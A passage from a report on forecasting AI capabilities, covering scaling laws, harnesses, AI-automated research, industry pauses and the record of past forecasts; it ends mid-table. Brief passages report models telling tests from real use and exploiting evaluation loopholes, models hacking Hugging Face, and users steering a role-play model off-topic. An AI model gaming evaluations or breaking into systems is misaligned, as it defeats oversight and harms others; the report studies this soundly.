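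Du and colleagues conclude that some abilities appear suddenly, when a model's average error falls below a certain level. If they are right, the scaling law could help predict when a known ability will next appear, but only after someone has found the error level at which it appears. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

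For a defence planner, the strict score often matters more than the smooth one, because intrusion software that gets 29 of 30 steps right still fails to break in. The smooth score can give early warning, but only if someone has already thought of the task, divided it into steps and measured performance on them. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that models can never gain abilities suddenly, and their method does not reveal abilities that nobody has tested.

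Models could have many untested abilities. Wei points out in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that developers train a model only to predict the next word and do not specify the abilities that result. Nobody has tested every possible task. Ganguli and colleagues describe a game company that adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, after which players found that they could get it to discuss any subject. The problem of omission can therefore persist even after a model is in use.

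### Predicting test scores from smaller models

Researchers have since become fairly good at predicting some test scores before training. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, skipped the average error and fitted a curve directly to test scores:

−ln(Q) = A / C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing where the test is multiple-choice, and A and α are constants for each test. They fitted the curve to small models and used it to predict the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much training compute. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points across 12 tests, ranging from 0.5 points on science questions to 5.6 on school mathematics problems. They also note that OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's results on a coding test from models trained with as little as a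 thousandth of the compute.

But Krajewski and colleagues used only results at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. This rule leaves out the results a forecaster would need to predict a new ability. In the GPT-3 addition example, the rule would have kept the 8% result but excluded those below 1%. Estimating two constants takes more than one result, so the method could not have forecast the rise to 80%.

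In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used models from many developers to estimate, for each level of training compute, a score ceiling that only 2% of models should exceed. At 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems. They compared ceilings based on older models with the scores of newer ones. On four of six tests, the share of newer models below the ceiling was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, the ceiling for a given amount of training compute kept rising.

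These results are weaker than they appear. Only 2% of models should exceed the ceiling, so an error of two percentage points can mean that twice as many did. The best curve had an average error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a ceiling that ignored compute, so knowing the compute helped only modestly. The new models also came from only the next three months and were no larger than the old ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of training could raise the ceiling.

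Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to forecast the scores of other networks. Given the first 20% of a training run, it predicted scores over the rest of the run on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve. Its 80% intervals were also well calibrated, containing 77.6% of the results. The standard curve's errors were about four times as large on models with different designs, sizes and training data as on repeats of familiar runs. A company could use the network's forecasts to decide whether to finish a run, but they come too late for someone planning years ahead.

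In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, with less encouraging results. Performance improved predictably on only 18 of them (39%) as the average error fell. On the others, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped, or showed no clear trend. Small changes in the set-up also affected the trend. On one test of common sense, one research group found a clean trend, while another, which gave the models fewer answers to choose from, found an irregular one.

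The 2-point errors and the 39% are compatible because Krajewski and colleagues trained all their models in a similar way and left out scores near chance, while Lourie and colleagues counted every task, including those where small models showed no progress. Lourie and colleagues think better methods might make more tasks predictable. For now, forecasts of test scores are good when the ability is already visible in smaller models and the training method stays the same, but a planner worried about a new threat can't count on either condition.

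### Gains that training compute does not predict

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, showed how much a new training method can add. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built, GPT-4o, from May 2024, scores 1.77, while o1, from December of that year, scores 2.28 at its highest setting. At the usual rate of 0.55 units a year, that gain of 0.51 would have taken about 11 months, but OpenAI achieved it in seven. A smaller version, o1-mini, scores 2.16, which is higher than the 2.09 of GPT-4.5, a conventional model that OpenAI released in February 2025. A forecaster who went by model size would probably have ranked GPT-4.5 above o1-mini.

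Epoch's overall trend held up fairly well after this change, but the gains were uneven. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, attributes especially large improvements in mathematics, software engineering and science to letting models do more computing before they answer. A forecaster could have predicted the average correctly without predicting which fields would advance most.

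Extra computing time can also be used to attempt the same problem repeatedly. If a model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 99% chance in 100. Krajewski and colleagues measured the effect of repeated attempts on a coding test where software checks each answer. Success rose more slowly than independent attempts would imply, presumably because some problems were much harder than others. Models trained with more compute gained more from extra attempts. A formula fitted to results from smaller models with up to 32 attempts predicted the remaining results with an average error of 2.8 points.

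The benefit of extra attempts is fairly predictable if the forecaster knows how many there will be, but a defender can't know how much an opponent will spend. Repeated attempts also help some attackers much more than others. Someone looking for a flaw in a copy of a program can fail 99 times in private, while someone attacking a guarded site may get only one chance.

A model's abilities also depend on its harness, the software that passes it information, keeps track of what has happened and carries out its actions. For example, a model might solve 60% of a set of long puzzles with a simple harness and 90% with one that keeps a better record of what the model has already tried.

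The 60% would be fairer for comparing this model with others that used the simple harness. The 90% would be more useful to a planner who wants to know what a capable opponent could do with the model. A model's abilities can therefore improve months after its training ends if someone writes a better harness, with no increase in training compute for a forecaster to notice. The gain is not always large, and METR found only a small effect overall when it changed the software that runs its tests. A better harness helps most when the model already has the necessary skills but loses track of its work.

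### From a test score to a usable threat

A high test score supports only the first of the four claims in a threat forecast, that a technique is possible. An opponent still needs access to the model. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because the companies could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such safeguards may stop a small group that depends on a company's service, but they do less against a state that can train its own model or anyone who can download one of similar ability.

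The opponent also needs the model to work reliably in real conditions. A model that completes each of five stages of an attack 80% of the time would complete all five only 33% of the time if nobody corrected it. Bengio and colleagues found that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but still had trouble recovering from basic errors in long tasks and reasoning about physical space. Skilled operators can make up for some of these failures by checking each stage, but then the attack still depends on skilled people.

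Materials and practical skill matter much more for some threats than for others. An attack on a computer network is mostly software, so a model can do much of the work itself. Bengio and colleagues report evidence from AI companies that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. A biological weapon also requires materials, equipment and laboratory work, so a model may correctly explain a procedure to someone who still can't carry it out. Companies' statements that they could not rule out helping novices are a reason for caution, but they don't show how many novices would succeed.

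Tests can also underestimate a threat. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. A low score may also reflect a poor harness, too few attempts or a scoring rule that gives no partial credit. It should reassure planners only if testers tried the task with good tools and as much computing time as a serious opponent could obtain.

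## Whether AI that does AI research changes the pace

Most technologies do little to speed up their own development, which is one reason forecasters can extend their past trends. Computers help engineers design better computers, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that even in semiconductors, steady progress has needed ever more research effort. AI may be different, because much AI research consists of writing code and running experiments, and AI systems are learning to do both. If each system speeds up work on the next, forecasters can no longer rely on the doubling times that METR measured.

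People call this recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what the term covers. Some use it for any feedback at all, while others reserve it for AI that improves itself without human help (METR note, 2026). Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress would keep speeding up even if companies added no more people or chips.

### A simple model

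Let S be the level of AI software, measured so that S doubles when developers need half as much computing to get the same result. Let R be all the research anyone has done so far, and suppose that

S = R^r

The exponent r is the return to research. If r is 1, doubling the total amount of research doubles S. Suppose AI systems do all the research, at a speed proportional to S.

To double S, they have to multiply R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But they also work twice as fast as they did one doubling earlier. The time each doubling takes therefore changes by a factor of

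2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year. At r = 1.2, the next doubling takes 1.78 times as much research, but the researchers work twice as fast, so they finish in 11% less time. At r = 0.8, it takes 2.38 times as much research, so they need 19% more time even at double speed.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Years for 3 doublings | Years for 10 | Years for 20 |
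|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 3.6 | 25 | 164 |
| 0.9 | 8% longer | 3.2 | 14 | 46 |
| 1.0 | the same | 3.0 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 6% shorter | 2.8 | 7.7 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2.7 | 6.3 | 8.3 |

At r = 1.2, the doublings get short so quickly that S becomes infinite after about nine years. That can't happen, so something the model leaves out would have to stop the growth first. At r = 0.8, progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Yet the first three doublings take 2.7 years at r = 1.2 and 3.6 years at r = 0.8, and measurements of AI ability are so noisy that a forecaster could easily fail to tell which case applied.

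In the model, ideas get harder to find even at r = 1.2, where each doubling takes 78% more research than the last. This alone therefore doesn't settle whether progress will speed up. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas think ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. It adds that the outcome depends on whether this happens faster than AI gets better at finding them.

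### Estimates of the return to research

If software and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the logarithmic growth rate of software divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each triples every year, which gives an r of 1, the border between runaway growth and slowdown.

Other cited estimates of the yearly gain in software efficiency range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model, and using them would lead to very different answers.

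| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r if research effort triples each year | r if it doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest models) | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 3.3 |

Tripling is probably closer to the truth than doubling, because staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Even so, the estimates in the middle column range from 0.4 to 2.1, and r has to be known only to within about 0.1 to work out from the simple model whether progress speeds up or slows down. Companies have published little about their models' training compute since 2024, so the estimates rest mainly on older data.

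A common objection is that researchers need chips as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 on final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other work that did not go directly into a product. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would spend much of their time waiting. If, as a result, doubling S sped up research by only 41% instead of 100%, each doubling would take 26% longer than the last at r = 1.2, and progress would accelerate only if r were above 2.

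How much this matters depends on whether small experiments are good enough. If they are, better software lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. But one group of researchers found that methods have improved faster for large models than for small ones, which suggests that some improvements help only with a lot of computing. Another possible explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers looked for methods that suit large models because they expected to have more computing each year. An attempt to measure directly how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips was inconclusive.

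### How strong the feedback is now

The simple model assumes that research speeds up in proportion to S, whereas Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch's Capabilities Index to estimate how much improvements in AI have actually sped up research. By their estimate, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If r is 1, the feedback sustains itself when those 4.5 points also double research effort, which means about 15% more effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the feedback to sustain itself, switching to the newer model would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

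They estimate that the real gain has been at most about 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave engineers no clear benefit when it came out in February 2025. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, because staff were judging their own work. But 9% is an average, and the latest points may have raised productivity more than the early ones.

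Spending is another way to check. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI models for research indicates how much those models contribute. The paper's figures imply that this share would have to reach at least half before the feedback could sustain itself, but no company publishes it. OpenAI has said that the part of its research computing used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, but that could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

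Feedback too weak to sustain itself can still make progress much faster. Let f be the strength of the feedback, where feedback sustains itself at f = 1, and suppose staff and chips keep growing steadily. A 1% improvement in software then leads to a further f%, which leads to another f²%, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − f) times the original improvement. At 9% a point, f is about 0.56, and software would eventually improve 2.3 times as fast as it would without AI's help. At f = 0.9, it would improve ten times as fast. A forecast that ignored the feedback could therefore be badly wrong even without runaway growth.

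Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That puts f between 0.1 and 0.2, which would speed up software progress by only 11 to 25%. He and Cunningham's group agree that the feedback was too weak in September 2026, but their estimates lead to very different forecasts for the next few years.

### Evidence from inside the companies

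Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% six months earlier. "Leads" means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it entirely on its own.

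Anthropic reported these figures itself and used its own models to produce them. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records. Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each type of task was. The rating scale may also explain part of the sharp rise, because a task in which Claude does a little more each month doesn't count toward the 26% until its rating reaches "leads".

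The index measures who does the work, not how fast the research goes. If coding takes up half of a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic already can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) provides the best evidence on speed. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed researchers and saw test scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR was confident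 that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5, and 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5. METR's main estimate is a little higher, at 1.9 times, because it includes newer, unreleased models. The result surprised some specialists. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

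METR's estimate also depends a good deal on how the data are analysed. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on the AI news site Bot Mutiny, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times across different methods, and only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Infobae adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow.

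Outsiders can't check the work properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the removal in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that explaining the cause of the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

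Anthropic's staff estimate their own productivity gains to be much higher than METR's estimate for the company. The Indian Express reported that in informal polls, Anthropic's researchers said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If research effort really doubled while the models gained fewer than about 4.5 points, the feedback would already have passed the threshold in Cunningham's model. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff answered quickly and a faster researcher does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

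Naam finds no acceleration in public data, and he takes OpenAI's success rates on real research tasks as a sign that AI can automate only short pieces of research. His view conflicts less with METR's than it seems to, because METR counted models that had not yet been released. If METR is right, scores on public indexes should rise faster as Anthropic releases those models.

Tests of AI as a researcher give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which specialists rated research ideas from AI highly compared with ideas from people. In another study they cite, AI attempted four research projects by itself, and researchers found weaknesses in both its judgement and its execution. In the companies' own tests, models usually beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to make a program more efficient, but did badly at complex debugging.

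This pattern suggests that AI may speed up some parts of research and not others. If two processes each take half the computing needed to build a model, nearly eliminating the computing for one only halves the total. A company could then improve twice as fast for a year and return to its old pace once the easy part had little room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and one year of faster progress at Anthropic isn't enough to rule it out. The writer Dwarkesh Patel, who is more optimistic about automation, argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models improved very quickly because software could check their answers and they could practise thousands of times. The comparison fits work on making training cheaper better than it fits choosing which problems to work on.

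Waiting for clearer evidence may not settle in time whether automated research will change the pace of AI progress. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that existing evidence is too poor to forecast automated AI research, and that extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

### Chips, power and money

AI progress has also depended on a fast rise in computing. The world's supply of AI computing has grown about 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*. Much of that growth was possible because factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips. Companies also had vast amounts of digital text to train on. They can use up these reserves only once, so later growth will need new factories,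 power stations and data.

Money could also run short. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while AI companies' revenue has typically grown about threefold a year, according to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues. Cheaper chips make up some of the difference, and investors fund much of the rest. Investors can keep doing so only while they expect large profits, and eventually the cost would exceed what the whole economy could pay. But money can also strengthen the feedback, because better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips.

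According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks shortages of energy and chips are unlikely to stall progress, because it sees no flattening in the trends so far. This is weak evidence, since growth that will later level off looks much like exponential growth at first. METR's staff, who had more evidence, saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but they were not confident in that conclusion and had changed their minds about possible obstacles several times during the assessment.

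A chip shortage could make a forecast wrong without stopping progress. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that adding agents and computing power leads to more and more duplicated and wasted work, so progress will look more linear than exponential. On that view, the pace of progress might barely change even if AI did most of the research.

### Pauses as a forecasting problem

Companies can also slow down on purpose. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI also urged a slower pace, but President Trump rejected new rules and called fears about AI a hoax.

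A pause's effect on a forecast depends on its length and scope. If AI ability doubles every four months, a complete pause leaves it about 8% below the trend after two weeks and at an eighth of the trend after a year. Pausing one kind of training while other research continues would slow progress less, and researchers could use the time to prepare the next model.

Past data are little help in predicting decisions to pause, because there have been far too few pauses to estimate how often they happen. According to Second Thoughts, only five companies have been able to spend enough to build a leading general-purpose model, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, set the pace. A board decision at either company could change the trend for everyone, whereas thousands of firms make solar panels, so one factory closure hardly changes the trend in that industry.

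Each company's decision also depends on what it expects the others to do. The Next Web reports Anthropic's view that a company pausing alone would only change which company leads. A company might refuse to pause alone but agree to pause if its rivals did too, so small changes in trust between a few people could make the difference between no pause and a long one. Public statements are a poor guide to what companies will do. METR found fast progress at Anthropic while Amodei was calling for a slowdown, although most of the period it measured came before his essay.

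Forecasts, like accidents, can change minds quickly. If many people believe a warning that AI will soon improve itself, a pause in AI development becomes more likely, and the pause could then make the warning look wrong. The same warning could instead persuade a government that it has to build self-improving AI first.

Governments and local communities add further uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues note that the Trump administration had mostly left AI companies alone until Anthropic's Mythos model prompted it to react. They also cite a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Forecasters cannot predict county planning disputes from trends in benchmark scores, but enough of these disputes could limit the supply of computing.

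A forecaster can account for a possible pause by giving one range for progress without it, another for progress with it, and a separate probability that it will happen. That probability would be mostly judgement. Tetlock's specialists had little success forecasting border changes 25 years ahead, which also depended on a few leaders and local events, and nobody has a comparable record of forecasting decisions about AI.

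## How past forecasts of AI have turned out

In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. By 1985, computers could do very few people's jobs. Other people have since given dates for human-level AI that also passed without it. Since 2021, though, forecasters have made large errors in the other direction, mostly by underestimating how well AI would do on tests.

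### Early dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, from a collection going back to 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, but about a third (34 of 95) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 had tended to place it about as far ahead.

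A date about twenty years away is convenient for a forecaster because it is near enough to make current work seem important, but too far off for anyone to prove the forecast wrong during the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala considered the cluster only weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. They also found little support for the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

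Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, says in its post *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that this finding was a mistake, because the data never recorded who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that showed how each person reached a prediction, where "expert authority" was one possible entry. As a result, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and at least four others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that they made an error.

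Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictors' occupations. People working specifically on general AI put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions and futurists in 47%, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. These differences come from small samples and don't show which group was more accurate. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction that had come due was wrong and nobody could score the rest yet.

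Famous predictions may also be a poor guide to what most researchers thought. AI Impacts suggests that published dates tend to be too early because optimists are more likely to enter the field and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, and most did not expect human-level AI by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have counted this whole survey as one prediction. Polling the field in the 1970s would have given a planner a better forecast than relying on Simon's prediction.

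Armstrong and Sotala give two reasons to expect poor forecasts of human-level AI, whoever makes them. First, experts become good at judgements when they quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do, but forecasters of human-level AI had no such feedback because it had never arrived. Second, people can estimate fairly well how long a large amount of familiar work will take, with Moore's law an extreme example, but not when someone will have a new idea. Mathematicians, for instance, seldom try to predict when a famous problem will be solved. In many of the predictions, forecasters assumed that AI would arrive once computers reached a certain speed, without showing that no new ideas were needed.

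### The 2021 contest on test scores

Forecasts of benchmark scores avoid some of these difficulties because the result is a number and is known within a year or so. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, started a contest in which forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted what the best AI scores on four benchmarks would be in June of each of the next four years. Forecasters gave a probability for every range of scores, and each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool.

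*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasts did badly in their first year. On MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, the best score in 2021 was 6.9%. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, they expected 57.1% and the result was 68%. Forecasters had given almost no probability to scores this high on either test. AI also did somewhat better than expected at recognising actions in video, but somewhat worse at classifying images altered to fool it.

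The forecasters were not especially pessimistic about AI progress for the time. Their forecast of about 52% on MATH by 2025 had struck Steinhardt as surprisingly high, but AI almost reached that score three years early. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record and an interest in AI. The June 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

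Part of the error came from the contest's design. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could give, which probably made the MMLU forecast look worse than it should have. Timing mattered more. Google's Minerva model raised the MATH record from about 7% to 50.3%, and its result came out on the day the forecasts were for. The forecast of 12.7% was therefore far too low, but it would have been too high if the contest had ended a day earlier. A forecaster could have judged the general direction of research correctly and still had little chance of predicting the score on a particular day.

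Some forecasts made after this surprise were much better. In July 2022, Steinhardt and the forecasters on Metaculus, another platform, predicted the scores for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both well inside his expected range. The Metaculus forecast was similar and slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had the same year of evidence, plus an extra month, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range.

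Steinhardt also checked his reasoning and found that he had correctly expected most of the gain on MMLU to come from larger models. For MATH, he had listed most of the causes of improvement but forgotten that the next models would have more training data as well as more parameters. This suggests the better forecasts were not only luck, although two benchmarks in one year are little evidence.

### Superforecasters and specialists

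Superforecasters are people who have done unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments on many subjects. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, and to try to change each other's minds. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual outcome on the main AI questions.

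| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists were also too cautious, but on average they gave these outcomes two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The superforecasters' general skill at forecasting did not make up for knowing less about the field. In Steinhardt's account, their first answers on MATH gave a 5% chance of a score above 55% by 2024, because they had not expected a jump like Minerva's. Some specialists may simply have heard about Minerva before they made their forecasts.

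These four failures are related. Two of the tests are in mathematics, and all four results depend on how fast AI models improved in the same three years. Forecasters who underestimated that general rate were bound to do badly on all four.

The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. General caution about technology therefore can't explain the participants' errors on AI.

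Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than the simple rules "no change" and "the trend continues". The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat trend extrapolation either. The Institute also found no relation between people's accuracy on these short-range questions and how dangerous they thought the next century would be. A good record on benchmarks is therefore little reason to prefer someone's view of long-range risks.

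The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks AI scientists, people in industry, economists and superforecasters for new forecasts every month. The panel has already made a similar error. Its median forecast for the best score in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, was 14%. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the hard problems from the third quarter of 2025. Models may do worse on the new problems that the benchmark keeps adding, but the best score for 2026 can't now be below 33%, so the median forecast was too low by a factor of more than two.

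### Better forecasts of scores in 2025

Forecasters can also be roughly right about benchmarks. The newsletter AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly its readers, to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results.

| Measure | End of 2024 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
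| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at the current rate | $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

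Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The participants expected faster progress than most, and half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their results suggest that forecasters who expect trends to continue can predict scores a year ahead, but they don't show that experts in general have learned to.

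The forecasters did worst on Cybench, the benchmark closest to a military threat. Epoch looked at the reasons some of them gave and found that several had thought the benchmark looked hard and had not extended the existing trend. Others had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high scores for fear of scrutiny.

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the danger from its models. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score was about 0.26, slightly worse than the score from answering 50% each time. Many forecasters had not expected models to give meaningful help to people without expert training. However, three related questions are a very small sample, and a company's ratings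 depend on its policy as well as on the danger.

There is fairly good evidence that forecasters underestimate AI's scores, although the 2025 survey is a partial exception. There is less evidence that they overestimate its effects on the world. People often make both claims, and Epoch quotes Dwarkesh Patel's version, in which models become more impressive as fast as the optimists predict but more useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. Forecasters in the survey did overestimate public concern, but revenue, the survey's most direct measure of whether people find AI useful, was almost twice the forecast. It grew 4.8-fold in a year, while many forecasters had assumed it would double or triple.

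### Forecasts that ran too fast

*AI 2027* is the best-known recent forecast that predicted faster progress than has occurred. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published it in April 2025. In its scenario, AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. The group later estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in a later check at about 75%. A development that the scenario placed two years ahead would take about three years at the first rate and two years and eight months at the second.

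At those rates, the scenario ran about 33 to 54% too fast, which makes it of little use for deciding when to have a defence ready. But the forecasts for MATH in 2022 and for LiveCodeBench Pro underestimated progress by far more. The scenario was also faster than some of its own authors expected. Epoch notes that one of them, Eli Lifland, gave about 2031 as his median date for general AI. The group also graded its own work, which leaves room for generous judgements about what counts as progress. However, it publishes short-range forecasts in advance, most recently in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which makes its work easier to check.

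Forecasters on Metaculus have also moved their date for "weakly general AI" later, and by July 2026 it stood at August 2028. To qualify, a single system must be able to do several quite different things, including holding a convincing conversation and learning to play an old video game. Different systems might meet each condition before any one system meets them all.

### Why dates for general AI differ so much

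Current forecasts of general AI are decades apart, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. The harder of two Metaculus questions on general AI also requires a robot to assemble a model car. In July 2026, its forecast date was October 2032, four years later than the date for the easier question.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports much later dates from a survey of its panel in April and May 2026. The panel forecast when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that such AI existed. If it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. For experts, this amounts to roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so quoting the median date without the condition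 makes the forecast seem earlier than it is.

In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, asking some when machines would be able to do "every task" and others when they would be able to do "all occupations". The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, but the two groups' forecasts were 69 years apart.

| Forecasters | What has to arrive | Median date |
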